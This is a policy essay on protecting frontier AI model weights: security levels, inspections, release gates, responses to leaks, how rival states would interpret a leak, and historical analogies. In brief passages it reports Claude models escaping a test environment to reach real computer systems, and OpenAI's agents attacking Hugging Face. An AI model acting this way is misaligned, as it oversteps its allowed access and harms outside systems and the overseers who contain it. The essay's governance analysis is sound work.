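A duty to protect weights would not protect the know-how behind them, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes separate security levels for this know-how. Its theft undermines a training cap less than the theft of weights does, because the thief still has to do a training run that inspectors might find.

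### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a blog post, puts the frontier developers at roughly SL3. If this is right, they can resist criminals and most insiders but not a capable foreign intelligence service. Some may not reach SL3. *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, which would break RAND's storage rule for SL2.

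Anthropic's documents are fairly consistent with the SL3 estimate. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in May 2026, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but says it cannot assure any particular level of protection against future attackers. It plans to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, they name RAND's SL4 and call for protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

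OpenAI tightened its security after building a model that worried it. In August 2026, it announced stronger encryption and other protections for the weights of its more capable models, and paused any internal work on the then-unreleased Astra that did not meet the new requirements. Much of that work was still on hold when OpenAI later described its strictest safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber ability. The pause was responsible, but it also means that some work on Astra had been done under weaker controls. An agreement could avoid this by requiring the higher level of security before training starts, based on the abilities the developer expects the model to have.

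SL5 looks a little closer than it did in 2024. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, and IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says that developers could already use proven technology to build very secure centres for running finished models. However, Anthropic doubts that isolated networks are feasible within the next year or two, when it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

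These views can be reconciled. RAND's secure centres have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, which would suit an emergency service running one model but would be impractical for researchers who change a model every day. A limit that stopped new frontier training would remove much of this difficulty, since developers could keep their strongest existing models under this kind of security and use them only for approved purposes.

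### The evidence on theft

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences. Khanna warned in the letters, quoted in Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (a Reuters report in French translation), that China could erase the American lead with a single click by stealing an advanced model's weights, and that theft by a hostile group could endanger all of humanity. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

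Senator Jim Banks had written to nine companies in April with similar questions. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), he asked whether they could prevent Chinese theft of their models and whether they had a policy of telling the government about security threats. Two members of Congress had to ask for this information, which suggests that the government did not routinely receive it, or at least did not share it with them.

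Alper reports many alleged cases of Chinese companies distilling American models but few known cases of weight theft. Theft may be rare, perhaps because distillation is easier, or victims may not notice it or tell anyone. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. RAND also says that most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. The short list of known thefts is therefore only weak evidence that weights are safe.

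The best-documented losses were leaks that did not require sophisticated hacking. LLaMA apparently escaped through somebody with approved access, and an employee of a customer leaked Miqu. In a similar case in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's systems. They used it to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, but nobody took any weights. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider told Anthropic about it. States should probably worry about contractors and customers at least as much as about foreign hackers.

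### Checking security without seeing the weights

Other governments will not take a developer's word that its weights are secure, but wider inspections give them more chances to steal the weights or learn how to. RAND lists authorised access as one of 38 ways that weights can be stolen, and an inspector from a rival state may also work for its intelligence service. Even an honest inspector might carry a compromised device, such as the $180 USB cable RAND mentions, which can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

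Descriptions of the defences are sensitive too, since an inspection report that listed every weakness would help a thief. Anthropic leaves details out of its public roadmap partly to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time staff, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through "managed access". A state receiving a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but it must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in some other way. Inspectors could similarly check guards, locks, network connections and access records without touching the machines that store the model weights.

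Inspectors could also track declared copies of the weights. The developer would run an agreed program to compute each copy's hash while the inspectors watched. They could record the hash without learning anything useful about the weights. A matching hash at the next visit would show that the declared file had not changed. If an unaltered copy appeared online, its hash would identify the leaked model.

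Undeclared copies are harder to find. Inspectors could choose servers at random and have the developer run a program on them that reports only whether it found any large weight files. Suppose 5 of a company's 1,000 servers hold forgotten copies. If inspectors search 100 servers, they have about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one copy. They would need to search about 370 for a 90 per cent chance. A company determined to cheat could keep a copy in an undeclared building, so the method is better at catching carelessness, which is most of what a duty of reasonable care covers.

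Inspectors could test the defences with a decoy. The developer would fill a file of the right size with random numbers and protect it the same way as the real weights, and hired experts would try to steal it. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) already includes regular attempts of this kind. Foreign governments could help choose the experts, but they would learn only whether the experts succeeded, and only after the developer had had time to fix any weakness. The experts would still learn a lot about the system, so both sides would have to trust them.

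Under a sensible division of labour, each state's regulator would examine its developers in detail, while foreign inspectors would check the regulator's work and witness some of the tests. This would give foreign inspectors less certainty than full access. The regulator might also protect a leading domestic company, so the agreement should let the other parties demand a repeat test when they have specific grounds for doubt.

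### Gates before a release

A developer can decide against publishing weights until the moment it uploads them. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a comparable one with hardly any testing. Requiring all developers to meet the same safety conditions before each step towards openness would address this inconsistency.

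The developer would first notify the other parties of the model's size, training computation, tested abilities and intended publication date. Those parties could then object or, with enough notice, prepare their defences. Notice alone does not stop a release, and thieves can learn from it which weights are worth stealing.

Next, testers would try to make the most dangerous version of the model that a determined misuser could produce. Removing its refusals costs little, so the harder choice is how much further training to try. One reasonable minimum is the amount the agreement allows without approval. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, this is 10²² operations, which would take a thousand H100s about seven hours and cost about $21,000 at $3 per chip-hour. At that price, testers could try several approaches, though a misuser with better data might still find one they missed.

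The altered model would be more dangerous than the original, so testers would have to guard it at least as carefully and delete it afterwards. They would also have to contain it while it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment.

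If the model passes, the developer could offer it on its own servers before publishing the weights, first to selected defenders and then to the public. OpenAI does something like this with Astra, although it has not proposed to publish the weights. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes a restricted group with access to the strongest functions and a general version with safeguards that may sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

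Staged access is valuable because the developer can reverse it. Once Anthropic learned of the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, it contained the problem within 90 minutes. If the contractors had held the weights, revoking their key would not have stopped them from using the model. For the same reason, sending weights to approved researchers, as Meta did with LLaMA, should count as publication rather than a cautious step towards it.

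Months of supervised use would still not show everything people could do with the weights, because users of a hosted model work behind its filters and usually cannot retrain it freely. The developer could learn more, while keeping the weights on its own servers, by letting selected testers customise the model there.

Mandatory testing has some political support. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Amodei wants it for both open and closed models. The American system in 2026, under Executive Order 14409, was voluntary. Five senators complained that the administration's standards for judging a model's risk were unclear (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). An international gate would need published standards from the start, or each government would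 suspect the others of approving their own companies' models and blocking everyone else's.

Release gates also do not affect a model that its developer never plans to publish. In his post on open weights on Anthropic's website, Amodei argues that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its military and security services. The training cap and the security duties would have to deal with that case.

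### What remains possible after a leak

Other governments need to know quickly that weights have leaked, but the developer itself may not know. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only a week after it happened. An agreement should therefore count the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers the leak, and treat inadequate monitoring as a separate failure.

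In a framework for American law, Anthropic (2026) proposes counting any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". An international rule could use the same trigger and require notice in two parts. Within a day, the state would name the model and say whether the weights were public or held by a thief. Within a week, it would describe the model's tested abilities, the hardware it needs and the safeguards it lacks. Early notice cannot bring back the file, and confirming that a leak is genuine attracts more people to it. After a secret theft, the state might do better to tell other governments privately while there is still some chance of recovering the copy.

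The obvious way for the United States and China to report a leak to each other is the incident channel they announced in September 2026. Even after the November summit, neither government had explained publicly which incidents qualify. They could agree in advance that a leak of any model above a set level requires a message. The channel might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it connects only two governments, and anyone in the world could download the leaked weights.

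Likely targets also need a warning detailed enough to act on. The developer still has a copy of the model, so it can use it to find flaws in widely used software and report them to the people who maintain that software. For biological risks, it could tell companies that make DNA to order which sequences to watch for. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended more sharing of threat information about Chinese models, and a similar system could cover leaked models. A small hospital with old equipment may still be unable to do much with a warning.

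Governments could also make a leaked model harder to use at scale. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so legal measures such as takedown requests may work better against them. Cloud companies could refuse to run a leaked model and check whether the weights customers load match it. This would make it harder for anyone without their own data centre to run thousands of copies at once.

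RAND recommends confidential computing to protect weights from theft, and its experts strongly favoured it. The technique encrypts data while a chip is working on it, so that even the data centre's owner cannot read it. A customer could therefore also use it to hide leaked weights from a cloud company, and hosts would have to make customers prove what they had loaded before letting it run. Even ordinary use can be hard to track, as the House committee found with much American use of Chinese open-weight models.

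After a leak, governments could pay for urgent repairs to important software and give maintainers access to the leaked model, or preferably to a stronger closed one. The secure centres that RAND recommends for emergency response would suit this work. With a good list of flaws, maintainers might repair a browser before most attackers had learned to use the model well. Biological defences take longer to prepare, so most of the work on them has to happen before any leak.

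Finally, the parties could lower the limit on unmonitored chips. The draft treaty allows sixteen H100s, which can hold a model of about 2.5 trillion weights at half a byte each. If the limit were four, the chips could hold at most 640 billion weights, slightly fewer than DeepSeek-R1 has. Four chips would also take 72 days, instead of 18, to do the 10²² operations of further training that the draft allows without approval.

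A lower allowance would bring many more universities and small companies under inspection, since four H100s cost only about $125,000. It would also do little about leaked models small enough to fit within it, or about people willing to run a large one slowly from ordinary memory. The parties might lower the allowance only until lawful models had caught up with the leaked ones.

After a leak, governments could raise the training cap so that everyone may build a model as strong as the leaked one. This would help defenders who need a model they can trust and adapt, but it would also reward whoever leaked the weights and give every developer a higher starting point. Letting only a few monitored laboratories adapt the leaked model for defence would provide most of the benefit at less risk.

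## How rivals would judge the originating state

After a leak, the originating state needs its rivals to help repair the software they all use, watch for the same misuse and perhaps accept a lower limit on unmonitored chips. Their willingness to help depends partly on why they think the leak happened, and at first they would have little evidence beyond the leaked file and the originating government's account.

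Rivals might conclude that the government arranged the leak or deliberately let it happen. They might blame negligence, if the government could have protected the weights but failed to make the effort. Or they might conclude that the government was unable to stop the leak, because an insider or a foreign intelligence service got past a serious defence. The law treats these cases differently, but a rival can stop cooperating on weaker evidence than a court would require.

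### Promises a government cannot keep

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with both foreign governments and domestic groups, and a deal has to be acceptable to both. *Voluntary defection* means a government breaks a deal because it would rather not keep it, while *involuntary defection* means it cannot keep the deal because people at home will not accept it. For example, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a method of valuing imports, but Congress refused.

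Putnam's idea of involuntary defection covers failed ratification in a broad sense, which includes labour unions refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme. A company that openly defies a ban on publishing weights fits this idea well, as does a court that strikes the ban down. An employee who secretly copies the weights fits less well, because the government never had a chance to bargain with that person. But in all these cases, other governments face the difficulty Putnam warns of in telling involuntary defection from voluntary, particularly since a government might claim that a deliberate breach was involuntary.

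He also argues that involuntary defection is more likely when few possible agreements would satisfy the domestic groups whose support is needed. If many of a country's AI researchers thought a limit was wrong, more people with access to weights would have a motive to leak them. A rival could therefore gauge some of the risk before signing by finding out what the other side's laboratory staff think of the agreement.

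At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels, although Congress had been blocking this. American negotiators had worked hard to persuade the other governments that he would promise only what he could deliver. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies and did so. Carter kept his promise more than six months later.

No government can honestly promise that weights will never leak, but a government can promise to guard them, admit inspectors and report any leak within a day. If it makes only these promises and keeps them, a leak does not mean it has broken its word.

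### What one leak is evidence of

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is acting in bad faith. It also thinks a bad-faith state has a 10 per cent chance of leaking weights in a given year, and a good-faith state a 2 per cent chance. Out of 1,000 such states, 200 would be acting in bad faith, and 20 of those would leak weights that year. Of the 800 acting in good faith, 16 would. Bad-faith states would therefore account for 20 of the 36 leaks, so after seeing a leak the rival should raise its estimate of the chance of bad faith from 20 per cent to about 56 per cent.

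Now suppose the state's security is known to be weak, so that it would have an 8 per cent chance of leaking even if it acted in good faith. Then 64 good-faith states would leak, and the rival's belief that the state acted in bad faith should rise only to 20 out of 84, or 24 per cent.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, which can be written as

odds after the leak = odds before × (chance of a leak in bad faith ÷ chance of a leak in good faith).

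| | Strong security | Weak security |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a leak in good faith, per year | 2% | 8% |
| Belief in bad faith before any leak | 20% | 20% |
| Belief after one leak | 56% | 24% |
| Belief after a second leak | 86% | 28% |
| Chance of another leak next year, after one leak | 6.4% | 8.5% |

The last row shows why weak security is a poor excuse. Weak security makes the state look more honest, but the rival should expect another leak sooner than it would from a state with strong security, which it distrusts more. If nothing improved, the chance of at least one more leak over ten years would be about 59 per cent with weak security and 44 per cent with strong security. The state with weak security may want to keep the agreement, but it has shown that it can't be relied on to do so.

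Weak security also makes it easier for a dishonest government to leak weights on purpose and blame its companies. Minimum security levels would make leaks rarer and that excuse harder to use.

A third country might also steal and publish the weights, perhaps to set the two parties against each other. If this risk added five percentage points to the chance of a leak from either kind of state with strong security, those chances would rise to 15 and 7 per cent, and one leak would raise the rival's belief only to 35 per cent. Evidence that foreign hackers often attack the state's laboratories should therefore make a rival slower to assume bad faith.

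The government's response to the leak is also evidence of whether it acted in good faith. Suppose a good-faith state has an 80 per cent chance of reporting a leak promptly and a bad-faith state has a 20 per cent chance. Prompt reporting would lower the rival's belief that the state acted in bad faith from 56 per cent to 24 per cent, while silence would raise it to 83 per cent. These updates are justified only if the two kinds of state behave differently, and a dishonest government that knew how rivals would interpret a prompt report could send one. Years of inspection records, or access for foreign experts to the laboratory's logs, would be harder to fake.

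These numbers are invented, and real governments would disagree about how likely bad faith was before the leak. A rival that began with a 60 per cent belief in bad faith would reach 88 per cent after a leak from the state with strong security, and 65 per cent even if it accepted that the state's security was weak. Governments as suspicious of each other as those in Washington and Beijing might mostly see a leak as confirming what they already thought.

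### Who gains from a leak

A rival can also ask whether the state had anything to gain. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argues that states care about how much others gain as well as how much they gain themselves. In a passage quoted by Lieshout, he writes that a state may leave an arrangement that brings it large benefits if it believes its partners are benefiting more. He expresses this as

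*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*),

where *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much the state minds the difference.

Suppose the country with the best AI model leaks it, and the model is worth 10 units to its nearest rival. The leader already had the model, so *V* is zero and *U* is −10*k*. The leader is worse off if it cares at all about its relative position, even before counting lost customers. A rival should therefore doubt that the leak was deliberate. If the probability that a bad-faith leader would leak were 3 per cent instead of 10, the 56 per cent in the first example would fall to 27 per cent.

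The calculation is different for a country in second place. Suppose publishing its best model costs its companies 1 unit in lost sales but costs the leader's companies 5, because customers stop paying for a slightly better closed model. Then *U* is −1 + 4*k*, which is positive whenever *k* is more than a quarter, so the country could consider the release worthwhile even though its own companies lose money.

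Under a limit, leaking the best model would be even less attractive to the leading country. Finke assumes the United States would enter an agreement about seven months ahead of China, and a working limit could preserve much of that lead for years.

A leading state might still have reasons to leak its model weights. It might want the agreement to collapse without being blamed. It might have many more chips than its rival, and so be able to run far more copies of a large model once both have the weights. Or an intelligence agency might act without the president's knowledge, for reasons that have little to do with the national interest.

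How much governments care about relative gains varies. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) ties this concern to the use of force, arguing that a state has more reason to fear a partner's larger gain if the partner could turn it into a successful attack. By that reasoning, a leaked model good at breaking into military networks would cause more suspicion between the great powers than one that helped terrorists make a pathogen, because the pathogen would threaten them all. Relative gains also matter less when there are many competitors, since hurting one rival may help another. A public leak benefits all the competitors at once.

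### How Americans read Chinese releases

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and released it for download on 27 July. Nobody doubts that the release was deliberate, but people disagree about why Chinese companies give such models away and whether their government is behind it.

Some American politicians compare Chinese models to equipment from the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that seven senators cited the programme to remove Huawei equipment from American networks when they asked the Commerce Department to examine Chinese models. Congress had already ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. According to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, which relays a New York Times report, the White House also saw a security problem but preferred banning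 particular models to a general ban. The same report says that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, which were undercutting their prices. OpenAI had publicly signed a letter opposing such restrictions.

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks the comparison with Huawei is useful but that Washington draws the wrong lesson from it. There is no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei back door used for state espionage. China gained power by selling cheap equipment on state credit until other countries depended heavily on it. In 2006, for example, the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia later had to bring in Huawei as a second supplier to recover some bargaining power.

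On this account, the weights attract customers to products and services that Chinese companies can charge for. Alibaba uses its free Qwen models to bring people to its cloud service. Large companies that host Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot. DeepSeek published a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's 2026 model running the day it came out.

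The evidence for a deliberate national strategy is suggestive, but other countries' dependence on the originating state is still weak. Sharma accepts that a country can keep a downloaded model forever and that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days. Several governments in Southeast Asia have mixed American and Chinese models to avoid relying on either country. American companies also use free models to sell other products.

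Beijing describes its AI policy as one of sharing. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share China's experience and products, especially with developing countries. China's action plan on AI governance promises to help those countries build their own AI capacity, and a new international AI cooperation organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai. But Sharma also reports that Beijing was considering export controls on the weights of its most advanced models. If it imposed them, Beijing would be putting its own advantage ahead of sharing, as other governments do.

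A company's position in the race seems to explain its behaviour better than its nationality does. Meta published weights when it was behind the leaders, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models closed. Alibaba withheld its flagship once it had a large business to protect. A follower's incentives would explain this pattern without a secret plan in Beijing. The pattern also suggests that Chinese companies would publish less if they took the lead, whatever their government said about openness.

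An agreement would change what other governments could infer from a release. At present a Chinese release breaks no promise, so it is poor evidence of whether China would keep one. If China had agreed not to publish models above a certain level and then approved such a release, a commercial motive would no longer excuse it.

### Whether most breaches are innocent

Political scientists and lawyers have argued since the 1990s about why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argue that governments seldom break them deliberately. More often the wording is ambiguous, the state cannot do what it promised, or the necessary changes take time. They acknowledge that nobody can prove how often states comply in general, and treat the idea that states tend to comply as a useful assumption.

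Their point about ability applies directly to leaks. Any government can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere, because only governments do that. Cutting sulphur dioxide is harder, since a state has to pass laws, write regulations and change the behaviour of power companies and drivers. Protecting weights held by private companies is a similar task, and even rich countries fail at such tasks. Inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where governments presumably had the will and the means to control exports.

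Chayes and Chayes also think a treaty can survive some violations, much as a speed limit is useful even though many people drive slightly above it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States protested for years and tied progress on new arms agreements to the issue, but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to dismantle the radar.

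Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only show that states sign treaties that are easy to keep. They call a treaty "deep" if it requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argue that deeper treaties need harsher punishment because states gain more by cheating on them.

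In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty to cut these by 5 per cent will hold if each side would answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of punishing forever cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the need for stronger punishment to support deeper cuts is more general. As a historical example, they cite the naval limits agreed in Washington in the 1920s, which were unusually ambitious. States broke them repeatedly. Japan's cruiser *Atago*, for instance, was 20 per cent larger than Japan publicly claimed.

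The two sides explain the same success differently. For decades, tanker captains ignored hard-to-check limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was close to perfect. Chayes and Chayes emphasise that port officials could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that officials could also detain a ship without the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day.

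A cap on AI training would be very deep by this definition, since it would stop companies from doing what they now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on. Downs and colleagues are probably right about the cap, because nobody trains a frontier model by accident, and a government that allowed it would usually have done so deliberately. Chayes and Chayes offer a better account of leaks, which can happen to a government that is trying to comply. The tanker case suggests combining the two approaches by requiring equipment that inspectors can check, such as hardware limits on how fast data leaves a building, and denying chips to laboratories that lack it.

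### Deterring the next leak

Punishing a state for a leak can affect what that state and others do afterwards, but it does not remove the weights from anyone's computer. According to Downs and colleagues, a punishment deters if the violator loses at least as much as it gained from the violation. That gain, which for a careless state is whatever it saved on security, may be quite different from the harm done to others.

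Suppose good security costs a country $500 million a year and reduces its chance of a leak from 8 per cent to 2 per cent. If other states punish only leaks, the penalty must be more than $500 million ÷ 0.06, or about $8.3 billion, before the spending is worthwhile. If inspectors instead have a 90 per cent chance of noticing poor security each year, a penalty of about $560 million is enough. Punishing poor security directly is therefore much cheaper, and it works before any weights have leaked. (The leader also has reasons of its own to prevent a leak, so the penalties it needs may be smaller.)

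Severe penalties for leaks also encourage concealment. A state has a reason to report a leak only if the penalty for a reported leak is smaller than the penalty for a hidden leak that others discover, multiplied by the chance of discovery. With an even chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding a leak would need to be more than twice the penalty for reporting it.

Permanent punishment, which game theorists call the grim strategy, would be worse still, because a single violation would end cooperation forever. If two states each had a 2 per cent chance of an accidental leak every year, an agreement run this way would have only a 45 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. At 8 per cent each, it would have less than a 4 per cent chance. A deep agreement needs strong punishments, but it also has to survive accidents. States could reserve the harshest response for illegal training and deliberate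 release, and respond to accidental leaks with inspections and repairs.

It is rational for a rival to forgive the originating state for a leak if the agreement still restrains something important. The harm from a file that is already public will be much the same whether the rival stays or leaves, so it should compare only the future effects of each choice. If the cap still prevents much stronger models, leaving could harm the rival far more than the leak did. But before forgiving, it should see evidence that the state has corrected the weakness that allowed the leak, or it accepts the same risk again.

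Rivals have less reason to forgive the state if it lied, if it refuses inspection, or if a series of leaks has made the cap nearly useless. Chayes and Chayes suggest that a treaty may collapse after enough violations, or after one very serious violation by a major power. The leak of a model far above the cap might be serious enough, even if the government meant no harm.

Finke adds that if states cannot physically halt each other's AI development, a great power's main reason to comply is the damage a violation would do to its reputation. Judging leaks fairly is therefore important, because a government that will be called a cheat no matter how careful it is has less to lose by cheating.

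### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

On 2 April 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people downwind. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, and when the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. It kept to that story for years, and some Western scientists found it plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible.

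The American government suspected that the Soviet laboratory had been making anthrax in quantities that no defensive research could justify, though it had no reason to think that the Soviet army had deliberately poisoned its own city. The Reagan administration formally accused Moscow of violating the convention, but the United States stayed in it and did not restart the offensive programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969.

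An accidental leak can reveal a deliberate breach. If a model trained in violation of an AI agreement leaked, its weights would be strong evidence that somebody had exceeded the agreement's cap on training. Rivals should then respond mainly to the training. The originating state would also have a strong motive to lie, as the Soviet government did about the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. A leak of an older model that the state had already declared would not reveal a hidden violation.

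The comparison fails in two ways. Leaked weights would give everyone the model, whereas the spores gave no other country a weapon. Anyone could also download and test a leaked model, while American officials had to rely on intelligence reports and accounts of the victims' symptoms. A false story about what the model could do would therefore probably not last 13 years, though one about who trained it might.

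### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment laboratory, secretly supplied enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, and also gave Libya a design for a nuclear weapon. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The following February, Khan apologised on Pakistani television and said that his government had not authorised any of the transfers. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him a day later, kept him under house arrest, and refused to let foreign investigators question him.

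Many outsiders doubted that Khan could have done all this without help from the Pakistani army, which guarded the nuclear programme. Khan later withdrew his confession. But the Bush administration publicly accepted Musharraf's assurances, and in June 2004 it designated Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. It needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and against al-Qaeda.

The evidence could have supported a much harsher judgement of Pakistan, but the United States had other reasons to be lenient. This is a problem for any theory in which rivals work out a state's motives and respond accordingly. After a leak of weights, rivals might likewise forgive a state with valuable trade or military ties, yet punish one with few allies for an honest accident. Governments avoided a full reckoning with Pakistan, but they did address the general weakness in April 2004, when the UN Security Council adopted Resolution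 1540. The resolution requires every country to have laws against private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction.

Pakistan had never joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not broken a promise under it. Khan also sold to a few customers, who still needed factories, materials and years of work. Libya handed over its equipment, but nobody could recover every copy of a model that thousands of people had downloaded. The closest parallel to a weights leak was the computer files of nuclear weapon designs that Swiss authorities found with suspected members of the network. The authorities destroyed the files, but nobody could be sure that no other copies existed.

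### The NSA's hacking tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had apparently come from the US National Security Agency. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Four weeks later, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demand payment. The attack forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and turn away ambulances.

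Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the tools to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. President Vladimir Putin cited Microsoft's statement to argue that American intelligence agencies were the source of the problem, and denied that Russia was involved. The US government did not publicly confirm that the NSA had made the tool. Its homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, blamed the people who turned it into ransomware, and in December the United States formally accused North Korea, which denied responsibility.

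Critics mainly accused the United States of hoarding dangerous tools and guarding them badly, and did not suggest that it had published them on purpose. The relative-gains argument predicts this, since the NSA had lost a secret advantage to everyone else. No government imposed a significant penalty on the United States, and punishment could not have stopped WannaCry or the NotPetya attack in June, which used the same tool. A patch that Microsoft had issued in March, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, did help, although many organisations had not installed it.

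American prosecutors convicted an NSA employee and a contractor of taking secret material home, but have never publicly shown who the Shadow Brokers were. In November 2017 the government published its rules for deciding whether to keep a software flaw secret or report it to the manufacturer. Washington thereby offered other countries modest reassurance without admitting fault.

The NSA leak is the closest of the three cases to a leak of weights, because it involved files that anyone could copy, an originating state with a technical lead, and a leaker whom nobody has publicly identified. But the United States had no treaty with other countries to keep such tools from spreading, so they could not accuse it of breaking one. The tools also depended on particular flaws, so a computer with Microsoft's patch was safe from EternalBlue. A capable model could look for new ones.
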